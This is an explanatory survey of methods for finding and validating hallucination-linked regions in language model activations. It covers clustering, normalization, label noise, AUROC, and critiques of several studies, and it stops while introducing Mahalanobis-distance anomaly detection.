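# Finding and Validating Regions of Language Model Activations Linked to Hallucination

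## What an activation region is and why labels are scarce

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that is wrong, which researchers call hallucination. One way to detect it is from the text alone, by comparing the answer with a reference or by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Another is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. If hallucinated answers cluster in a recognizable region of the space of activations, a monitor could flag an answer while the model is still writing it, without needing a reference answer.

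Finding such a region, or checking one that someone else has found, normally requires labels that mark which answers were false. These labels are expensive and often wrong. Much of the research therefore studies how well regions can be found and checked without them.

### From text to points in a space

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

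vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation, which many papers call a hidden state, is the value of this running sum at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

OLMo-7B, an open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a twenty-token answer produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. Researchers usually reduce these to one vector per answer. Some use the last token's activation at a single layer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the activations over all the answer's tokens, using vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.

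An activation made up of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as a pair of coordinates is a point on a map. Ordinary geometry still works in that space. The distance between two activations is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Multiplying an activation by a direction vector of length 1, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives how far the activation extends along that direction. When the dimensions outnumber the answers, some direction will separate almost any two groups of answers, including groups picked by tossing a coin. A clean split on the data used to find the direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction reflects a real difference between the groups.

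### False answers and unsupported answers

"Hallucination" covers both false statements about the world and statements that contradict a document the model was given. An example of the first, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is a model giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. For the second, if a document gives 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, the answer is true, but *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) counts it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

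The two standards are usually called factuality and faithfulness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines an unfaithful output as one that departs from its source, whether or not it is true, and a factual error as one that is false, whatever the source contains. But the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) treats low factuality as a separate problem from hallucination and criticizes earlier surveys for mixing them up.

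A region found with labels for one kind of fault is evidence about that kind, but it may not apply to others. For example, the model's activations when it ignores a document may differ from its activations when it misremembers a birthplace.

### Three meanings of "region"

Often a region is a dense group of points. An algorithm such as k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k centers, divides up the activations, and the researcher then calculates the share of each group that came from hallucinated answers. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) compressed vectors of 4,544 numbers to 100 numbers each, then applied this method. The clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had a slightly higher hallucination rate than the rest.

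A region can also be everything on one side of a boundary, such as every activation *h* for which *w* · *h* > *t*, where *w* is a direction and *t* is a threshold. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy transformer to show one way such a direction could form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false ones near other false ones, then telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. Some methods use several directions, which together make a subspace, and count an activation as inside the region if it reaches far enough along them.

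The remaining meaning is based on how the model's output changes when an activation is moved. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took activations *A* and *B* from two prompts and replaced *A* with a blend, *A* + α(*B* − *A*), raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the output had moved from the original. For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. The jump marks a boundary, where a small change to the activation changes the output a great deal. Some researchers suspect that hallucinations occur in this unstable zone, but Janiak and colleagues did not measure whether outputs were true.

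These definitions can pick out quite different regions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so that every answer was a dot on a page. Answers about geography form a tight patch on the left, answers about chemistry form a tight patch on the right, and the false answers in both patches sit in the upper half of the page. The model's output switches from place names to element names along a vertical line midway between the patches. A clustering algorithm finds the two patches, which differ in topic but have the same share of false answers. The direction that separates true answers from false ones runs up the page through both patches, and only the upper half of the page is linked to hallucination. The zone of high sensitivity is a vertical strip between the patches, where there are no answers.

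In real activations, a dense cluster may contain only one kind of hallucination. Cheang and colleagues sorted models' factual errors by whether the wrong answer drew on a strong association with the subject. They tested this by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the output changed. Giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace is an association error, because the two names often occur together in training text. Naming a plausible city for an obscure person, about whom the model has little information, is a groundless error. In one of the later layers of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, the groundless errors formed a separate cluster, while the association errors mostly overlapped with the correct answers. The cluster may also depend a good deal on the prompts' wording. Cheang and colleagues expected groundless errors to cluster because, when little information about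 the subject reaches the last token, features of the shared prompt template dominate.

Falsehood does not require instability either. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines its region as a ball around the average activation for uninformative inputs, such as an empty string or "Hello". Inside the ball, the model's output no longer depends on the input, so the region is very stable but undesirable.

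Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested stability directly on one small model. Of 61 prompts, 27 yielded both correct and hallucinated answers when sampled repeatedly. Akarlar copied activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. Averaged over layers, a hallucinated activation made a correct run go wrong in 68.5% of trials, while a correct activation fixed a hallucinated run in only 16.0%. This suggests that the hallucinated state is harder to leave. But the experiment used only eight prompts with three trials each, and part of the asymmetry may arise because only 10.4% of fresh samples were correct to begin with.

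### How much labeling a method needs

Methods differ in how much a researcher must know beforehand about which answers were false. Clustering and perturbation tests can run on activations alone. Some methods also need a reference set, a collection of activations from answers that somebody trusts to be normal, and treat activations far from that set as suspicious. Others train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on pseudo-labels, which are guesses about which answers are false, made by applying a rule. Fully labeled methods train on examples that were all marked by a person or checked against an answer key.

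In practice, methods whose names suggest they don't use labels sometimes do. The k-means study above chose its number of clusters by checking how close each cluster's hallucination rate was to 0% or 100%, which requires labels.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction from unlabeled yes-no questions. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A year later, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a classifier trained on statements labeled true or false. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) then described a detector trained on pseudo-labels for answers that the model itself had generated. The change in the source of the text matters as much as the change in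 labels, because Azaria and Mitchell composed most of their statements from tables of facts, and reading a ready-made sentence is different for a model from producing one.

### Scoring a detector

Most of these methods score each answer, with higher scores for answers that seem more likely to be hallucinations. The standard measure of how well the scores separate hallucinations from correct answers is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer.

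If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits a score such as a distance that has no natural cutoff. But it does not provide a threshold for flagging answers. Mistakes in the labels can also distort it. If the answer that scored 0.7 was really a hallucination that the annotator missed, the detector's true AUROC is 1. If the missed hallucination was the answer that scored 0.1, the true AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

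Cheang and colleagues found that a probe on the last token of LLaMA-3-8B separated groundless errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but separated association errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69.

### Why labels are costly and unreliable

Someone has to check each answer, and Du and colleagues point out that this work is ongoing because models and their outputs keep changing. Labels for one model's answers don't carry over when its successor gives different answers.

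Open-ended answers are harder to check. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 17 datasets covering tasks from trivia to summaries and computer code, with references that range from a single accepted answer to several. It uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge to mark each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and leaves abstentions such as "I don't know" out of the scoring. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates existing detectors, instead counts a refusal as a hallucination.

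In everyday use, there is usually no reference answer to check a model's answer against. Where a reference exists, it may be too short to cover every claim the model makes. Suppose the question is who wrote *Dracula*, the reference is "Bram Stoker", and the model answers that Bram Stoker wrote it and published it in 1897. The date is right, but it is not in the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two competing rules for such cases. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. The *Dracula* answer is therefore a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

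The choice of rule can change the labels drastically. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person independently label 300 of them. The two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). When GPT-5.4 judged the answers with a prompt based on faithfulness, its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. With a prompt based on factual correctness, it was 0.62 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 under either prompt, so even a capable judge may not apply the rule in its prompt. When the researchers removed extra detail from the answers, the share of correct answers wrongly marked as hallucinations under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

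People also disagree about labels, even for well-known facts. For part of their dataset, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for scientific facts that are well known to humans, along with their opposites, and had two annotators check the results. They removed 48 statements whose classification at least one annotator questioned, leaving 612. Removing disputed cases makes the dataset cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than what a deployed model would face.

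Simple automatic labels can misrepresent how well a detector works. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE with a judge model on 200 answers, selected to include a balanced share of cases where the two disagreed. Agreement with human annotators was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge, but neither figure describes ordinary answers because of how the sample was selected. The effect on detector scores does not depend on this sample. The detector EigenScore, which measures how consistent a model's activations are across several sampled answers to one question, reached an AUROC of 0.873 on one set of questions with ROUGE labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports 0.669 on the same questions with labels from the judge model.

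## Recording activations and clustering them

The most direct way to look for regions without using labels is to record the activations from many answers, sort them into groups and examine what each group contains. Standard software sorts them quickly, but the groups depend heavily on earlier decisions about prompts, tokens, layers and scaling. Researchers disagree about several of these decisions.

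### Prompts and answers

Clustering tends to split data along whatever varies most. If the prompts cover history, chemistry and cooking, the clusters will probably match those subjects. Clustering each subject separately can help. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They took 3,800 math problems from five sources and clustered each source separately for each of eight models. It can also help to sample many answers to one question, so that the correct and false answers share a prompt. That only works for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which were fewer than half of the prompts in Akarlar's experiment.

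Researchers can save the activations as the model writes each answer, or feed the prompt and finished answer back through the model in one pass afterwards. Both methods give the same numbers, apart from rounding, because an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers in a mix of Hindi and English, used replay to store every layer at two token positions for about 5,600 answers per model. For a model with 33 stored layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes roughly 3 gigabytes, so there is little reason to choose a layer before recording.

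### Which token to keep

The activation at the last token of the prompt is available before the model writes anything, so it suits a monitor that should warn in advance. But all answers sampled from the same prompt share that activation, so it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones.

Many studies use the last token of the answer because it comes after everything the model wrote. But models often keep writing after they have answered. In an example from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked where in Missouri a radio station is. It answered "The Ozark Mountains", then restated this until it hit the length limit, so its last activation came from the middle of a repetition. Wang and colleagues instead took the last token of the first sentence, which improved every detector they tested. The gain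 was much larger for Llama than for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stops after one sentence anyway.

Earlier work found an even stronger signal at the token that states the answer, such as the name or the date. Finding that token usually requires a reference answer or a second model, and a researcher who already has reference answers has little need for the region.

Averaging activations over the answer keeps some trace of an error in the middle of a long response. But the average includes activations from early tokens, computed before most of the answer existed, and Wang and colleagues cite studies in which averages did worse than the last token. The average should exclude the prompt. *Grounding Probes* drops the tokens of the source passage and the question because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same passage share them. With a 500-token passage and a 20-token answer, an average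 over everything would give the answer less than 4% of the weight.

The choice of which tokens to average also matters because, in some models, a few tokens have enormous activations, and a single one can dominate the average. These tokens are often at the start of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B these activations keep nearly the same length and direction whatever the input.

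### Which layer to read

Wang and colleagues used labeled data to train a classifier on each layer and found that one of the middle layers always detected hallucination best, though which one varied considerably between models and datasets.

They also proposed a way to choose the layer without labels, based on intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which points vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2. To estimate it, measure the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor, *r*₁, and to its second nearest, *r*₂. In a space of intrinsic dimension *d*, the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ follows the density

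*f*(μ) = *d* · μ^−(*d*+1), for μ ≥ 1

so the average of ln μ is 1/*d*. If that average is 0.1, for example, the intrinsic dimension is about 10.

The estimate usually peaks in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects the wording of the next token. They choose the layer at the earlier peak, ignoring small bumps on the way up. On five sets of questions, classifiers at the chosen layers averaged an AUROC of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. This rule needs no labels, and choosing the layer by the classifier's error on labeled validation data did no better on the same questions, averaging 0.725 and 0.846.

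This is good evidence of where the information is, but it doesn't show that the answers form clusters there, which k-means requires.

### The narrow cone

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which measures direction and ignores length:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0. But activations from unrelated text are often much more similar, as if they all lay inside a narrow cone. This is called anisotropy, and its degree depends on the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average similarity between different prompts of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 for Pythia.

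When activations lie in a cone, cosine similarity is nearly useless on the raw vectors. For example, the points (100, 1) and (100, −1) have the same large first coordinate and opposite small second coordinates, and their cosine similarity is 9,999/10,001, or about 0.9998. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

Researchers still debate why the cone exists. An older explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in a consistent direction, so the whole cloud drifts away from the origin. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes and should have much less trouble with rare words. Those models also had cones, including some of the narrowest, as did most of the speech and image models they tried. When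 they added a shared offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. During the training of a BERT model, the vectors that attention compares drifted along a shared line as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues conclude that attention itself produces part of the cone.

Sometimes a few coordinates dominate the distances between activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated both cosine similarity and ordinary distance in the later layers of four older models. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Removing that coordinate almost completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. The rogue dimensions affected the models' predictions much less than they affected similarity, and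 they correlated strongly with punctuation and a token's position in the text. Clustering on raw distances might therefore group tokens by little more than their position.

### Normalizing

According to earlier work that Godey and colleagues describe, subtracting the average activation removes most of the cone. This helps with cosine similarity but has no effect on k-means, which uses straight-line distance, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

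A researcher has to rescale the coordinates to change those distances. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate outweighs another simply because its numbers are larger. *Grounding Probes* does this too. The drawback is that coordinates containing mostly noise then count as much as the rest.

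The other common choice is to subtract the average and then scale every vector to length 1, as in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026). Scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, which is a loss if activations for hallucinated answers differ from the rest more in length than in direction.

Removing the cone completely may also be a mistake. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a space whose points spread evenly in all directions is not always compatible with clusters.

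### Reducing dimensions

Distances in thousands of dimensions are slow to compute and tend to become similar to one another, so most pipelines compress the activations before clustering, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The researcher keeps only the first few directions.

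The number of principal components to keep depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where some values reach about 8,000, one or two components hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, where the largest values are only 30 to 40, capturing that much variance takes hundreds of components. Running PCA on unscaled Qwen activations can therefore show little more than two outlier coordinates.

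A deeper problem is that PCA ranks directions by variance, and hallucination may account for very little of it. Wang and colleagues found that, at the last token of Llama's answers, the variance between correct and false answers was at most 0.0016 times the variance within each group.

### How k-means works

The algorithm takes a number of clusters, *k*, and proceeds as follows:

1. Place *k* centers, for example on *k* randomly chosen points.
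2. Assign every point to its nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared distance from points to their centers, so the process always stops. It may stop at a poor solution, so researchers run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the smallest total.

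Adding numbers to the earlier example of geography and chemistry answers illustrates the problem. There are 100 answers, 25 for each combination of topic and truth. Geography answers sit at −10 on the topic axis and chemistry answers at +10. True answers sit at −1 on the truth axis and false answers at +1.

With *k* = 2, splitting by topic puts the centers at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Every point is 1 unit from its center, so the total squared distance is 100. Splitting by truth puts the centers at (0, −1) and (0, 1). Every point is then 10 units from its center, and the total is 10,000. K-means run from several starting points returns the topic split, and each cluster is exactly half hallucinations. A researcher who then checked the labels would conclude that the activations contained no information about truth, although the truth axis separates the answers perfectly.

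If the centers start at (0, −1) and (0, 1), k-means leaves them there because each point is already nearest to the center on its own side. But this solution is then discarded because the topic split has a smaller total.

Standardizing helps only partly. Dividing the topic axis by 10 puts the four groups at the corners of a square, so the two splits tie at 100. But real activations have far more than two features, and after standardizing, any of them could determine the split. Setting *k* = 4 recovers all four groups in this simple example, but the output doesn't indicate which two are false.

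Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, produced much the same failure in a real model. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla a set of movie reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative, and ran k-means with two clusters on the activations. On the plain prompts, the clusters matched the reviews' sentiment well. When the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the clusters followed the added word instead, and accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. A less artificial distraction, a sentence giving a character's opinion of the review, had a similar effect.

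To remove the topic, Burns and colleagues fed the model each question twice, once with each possible answer, and subtracted one activation from the other. They then split the differences along their top principal component. In the toy example, a true and a false answer about geography differ by (0, 2), so the topic cancels out. This works for yes-no questions, where a researcher can write both answers in advance. It is much harder to apply to free text, and in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments pairing didn't cancel the added words.

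### Alternatives to k-means

K-means puts every point in a cluster and favors round clusters of similar width. Density-based methods define a cluster as a crowded area surrounded by emptier space, so it can be any shape, and they leave isolated points unassigned. DBSCAN, an early density-based method, uses a single density threshold for the whole dataset. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), which analyzes student essays, describes how DBSCAN's successor, HDBSCAN, improves on this by finding both tight and loose clusters in the same data.

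HDBSCAN replaces the distance between two points *a* and *b* with

max{ *d*(*a*, *b*), core(*a*), core(*b*) }

where core(*a*) is the distance from *a* to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. Here *k* is a number of neighbors, not of clusters. A point in an empty area has a large core distance, so it is far from everything under this measure and can't form a bridge between two crowded areas. The algorithm links the points into a tree, cuts the tree at every density level and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of levels.

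The researcher chooses the minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) raised that minimum well above the default to avoid producing many small clusters. The resulting clusters depend on the settings. When *ProbeLLM* (2026) varied them while grouping language model failures, the average consistency of the groupings ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models.

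If some scatter were added to the toy example, HDBSCAN could find four groups if the scatter were small compared with the gap of 2 between true and false answers. If the scatter filled that gap, HDBSCAN would find two groups, one for each topic.

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a blend of *k* bell-shaped clouds:

*p*(*x*) = π₁N(*x*; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π*ₖ*N(*x*; μ*ₖ*, Σ*ₖ*)

Each cloud has a share π of the points, a center μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how it stretches, so clouds can be long and thin. Fitting alternates between two steps, as in k-means. The first calculates the probability that each point came from each cloud, and the second re-estimates the clouds using those probabilities as weights. Each point ends up with a graded membership, such as 70% in one cluster and 30% in another.

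That flexibility requires many more parameters. In 4,096 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries for each cloud, far too many to estimate from a few thousand answers. In 20 dimensions it has 210, so mixture models depend even more on the compression step. In the toy example, splitting by topic still gives the better fit with two clouds, because each cloud can be compact instead of stretching across both topics.

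### Reading the clusters

The next step is to work out what the clusters contain, and a common starting point is the silhouette score. Each point's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is close to 1 when clusters are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap completely.

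Goudarzi and colleagues used this score to choose between 5 and 12 clusters, without labels. They clustered summaries of how strongly each part of the model responded during a solution, which they normalized to length 1 and compressed to 20 dimensions. They then compared the clusters with 200 random partitions that had the same group sizes, and the k-means clusters scored higher than every random partition for all 40 combinations of model and source. This is weak evidence of real structure, because k-means searches for compact groups and would probably beat random partitions even on data without distinct clusters.

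Their other checks provide stronger evidence. For each cluster, they took the five solutions nearest the center and asked two language models whether at least four shared a specific approach. The judges found a shared approach in 77 to 82% of real clusters and in 6 to 11% of control groups drawn from the same source. Asking a model to solve the same problem by a different approach usually moved the solution to another cluster, while rewording the problem usually didn't. The clusters were therefore real and reflected how the model solved a problem, but nothing in the study indicates that they reflected whether the solution was right.

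Wang and colleagues' data offer a direct test of whether correct and false answers form clusters. They computed the silhouette score with the true labels as the groups, at the layers their rule had chosen for Llama:

| Questions | Classifier AUROC, last token | Silhouette, last token | Silhouette, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
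| HotpotQA | 0.781 | −0.000 | −0.001 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.006 | 0.101 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.786 | 0.012 | 0.261 |

On HotpotQA, a trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 even though the activations for correct and false answers overlapped almost perfectly. K-means would not have separated the two groups. Recording activations at the end of the first sentence instead helped on the other four datasets, but only PsiLoQA shows anything close to visible separation.

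Somewhat more encouragingly, *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that hallucinated and supported answers partially cluster in two-dimensional PCA and t-SNE plots. t-SNE places similar points close together but distorts larger distances, so clusters that appear in its plots need to be checked in the original space. Some kinds of error do form their own clusters, as Cheang and colleagues found for groundless errors.

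### FalseCite

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* introduces FalseCite, a dataset of 82,000 false claims, many with an invented citation attached. For the clustering, the researchers gave the models false claims with randomly chosen citations, such as a claim about Led Zeppelin attributed to the World Health Organization, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was a hallucination. PCA and k-means then produced the nearly patternless clusters described earlier. Two of the clusters had a slightly higher hallucination rate, but two features of the design make even that difference hard to interpret.

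The researchers used labels to choose the number of clusters, *k*. A cluster with a hallucination rate of 20% scored 20 and one at 95% scored 5, and they picked the *k* with the lowest average score. Increasing *k* tends to improve this score even when the activations contain no information about hallucination, because small clusters are more often lopsided by chance. If every vector had its own cluster, the score would be a perfect 0. The average also gives a cluster of three vectors the same weight as a cluster of three thousand. A fair version would choose *k* on one set of answers and measure hallucination rates on another.

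The imbalance in layers is more serious. Each hallucinated response supplied vectors from only five selected layers, while each of the other responses supplied 32, one from every layer. To select the five, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark which tokens were hallucinated, then ranked the layers by how closely their attention statistics correlated with those marks. Layers can't be ranked this way for a correct response, because its marks are all 0 and nothing can correlate with them.

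Suppose there are 100 hallucinated responses, which supply 500 vectors, and 100 correct ones, which supply 3,200. Only 13.5% of the vectors then come from hallucinations, although half of the responses do. A clustering that carried no information would put every cluster near 13.5%, which looks fairly pure by the study's own score. Suppose also that the selection always picks the same five layers from the hallucinated responses. Those layers contain 500 hallucinated vectors and 500 correct ones, so their hallucination rate is 50%, while the rate in the other 27 layers is 0%. Any clustering that groups vectors by layer would then show a large difference in hallucination rate, even if hallucinated and correct activations were identical.

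Real selections vary from response to response, so the distortion would be smaller, but the clustering probably did follow layers to some extent. The plotted vectors form a horn shape for hallucinated and correct responses alike, which the researchers attribute to the way activations change from layer to layer. Differences between layers could easily explain the slightly raised rate in two clusters. They may also have hidden a real pattern, so the lack of a clear one doesn't show much. Recording the same layer for every response would have avoided both problems.

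The labels add noise of their own. GPT-4.1 was 75.2% accurate when the researchers tested it on another hallucination benchmark.

### Korun's three types

A more ambitious proposal is that different kinds of hallucination occupy different places relative to the clusters. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, defines three:

- Center-drift: the prompt gives little guidance, and the model falls back on generic words near the middle of the space.
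- Wrong-well: the model commits to a coherent cluster that doesn't fit the context.
- Coverage gap: the prompt combines ideas absent from the training data, and the model ends up where there are no clusters.

Korun first checked whether the necessary clusters exist in token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The tests covered 11 models and did not involve any hallucinations. In all 11, k-means with *k* = 40 produced clusters whose members were more similar to their own center than to the other centers. This is weak evidence, because k-means assigns each point to its nearest center. When Korun compared the members of a cluster with one another instead, the effect was weaker and often not statistically significant. The arrangement of opposites such as "hot" and "cold" matched Korun's expectations in all 11 models, and the relationship between a vector's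 length and a word's rarity did so in 9.

In the next paper, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), Korun tried to induce these types of hallucination in GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type. For example, "It is" was meant to cause center-drift, "The bank announced record levels of" to cause a wrong-well error, and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" to expose a coverage gap. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

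Coverage-gap prompts were the only type that stood out, and the difference was in vector length. In the lookup table, their tokens had longer vectors than wrong-well tokens. This difference was significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the model's last layer, coverage-gap activations were instead the shortest in 19 of 20 runs, with an average length of 237, compared with 246 for center-drift and 244 for wrong-well. However, the difference from center-drift was significant in only 4 runs. No measure reliably separated center-drift from wrong-well prompts.

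Even the coverage-gap result may only reflect how rare the words are. Those prompts contain rare or invented words, and rare words tend to have longer vectors in GPT-2's lookup table, so a prompt full of jargon that elicits more jargon would by itself produce the difference in the lookup table. Nobody checked whether the continuations were hallucinations of the intended type, or hallucinations at all, and for a prompt like "It is", it is unclear what would count as a false continuation.

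The paper's most useful finding is statistical. Fifteen prompts with 60 tokens each give about 900 activations per type, and it is tempting to treat them as 900 independent cases. But tokens from one continuation share a prompt and a subject, so they resemble each other. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of tokens, *m* is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between tokens from the same prompt. With ρ = 0.1, 900 tokens are worth about 130 independent cases. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 30.

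Korun ran each test twice, once on individual tokens and once on a single average per prompt. Significant results were 4 to 16 times as frequent in the token-level tests. In the worst case, which compared wrong-well and coverage-gap tokens by their similarity to the nearest cluster center, the difference was significant in 80% of runs on tokens and 5% of runs on prompt averages. Any study that counts several layers or tokens from one answer as separate cases, as FalseCite does, may overstate significance in the same way.

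The cone was part of the difficulty. In GPT-2-small's last layer, the average similarity between an activation and its five nearest cluster centers was above 0.98 for every type. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) addressed this by whitening the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Before whitening, the first 16 of 768 components held 98% of the variance. After whitening, with 30 prompts per type, wrong-well tokens were closer in direction to their nearest cluster center than coverage-gap tokens were to theirs in all 20 runs, as Korun had predicted. The difference was moderate and remained significant after correction in 8 of the runs.

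Another measure, how evenly a token's similarity spreads across the clusters, had looked even better. With the original 15 prompts per type, it separated center-drift from coverage-gap prompts in 65% of runs after correction. When Korun doubled the number of prompts, it did so in only 1 run in 20. The original 20 runs did not reveal the problem because they all used the same 15 prompts for each type.

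## Flagging activations that differ from a trusted set

Anomaly detection, unlike k-means, starts from a set of trusted activations. The researcher fits a mathematical description to them, then scores each new activation by how far it departs from that description. The researcher doesn't need to collect or label false answers, but the method only works if hallucinated answers produce unusual activations and correct answers don't.

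### Mahalanobis distance

The obvious score is the straight-line distance from the average of the reference set. But activations vary far more along some directions than others, and straight-line distance treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance measures each departure against the variation that is normal in its direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes it among the scores that use a model's internal states. The formula is

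*d*(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) )

where *x* is the new activation, μ is the average of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the extent to which each pair of coordinates varies together.

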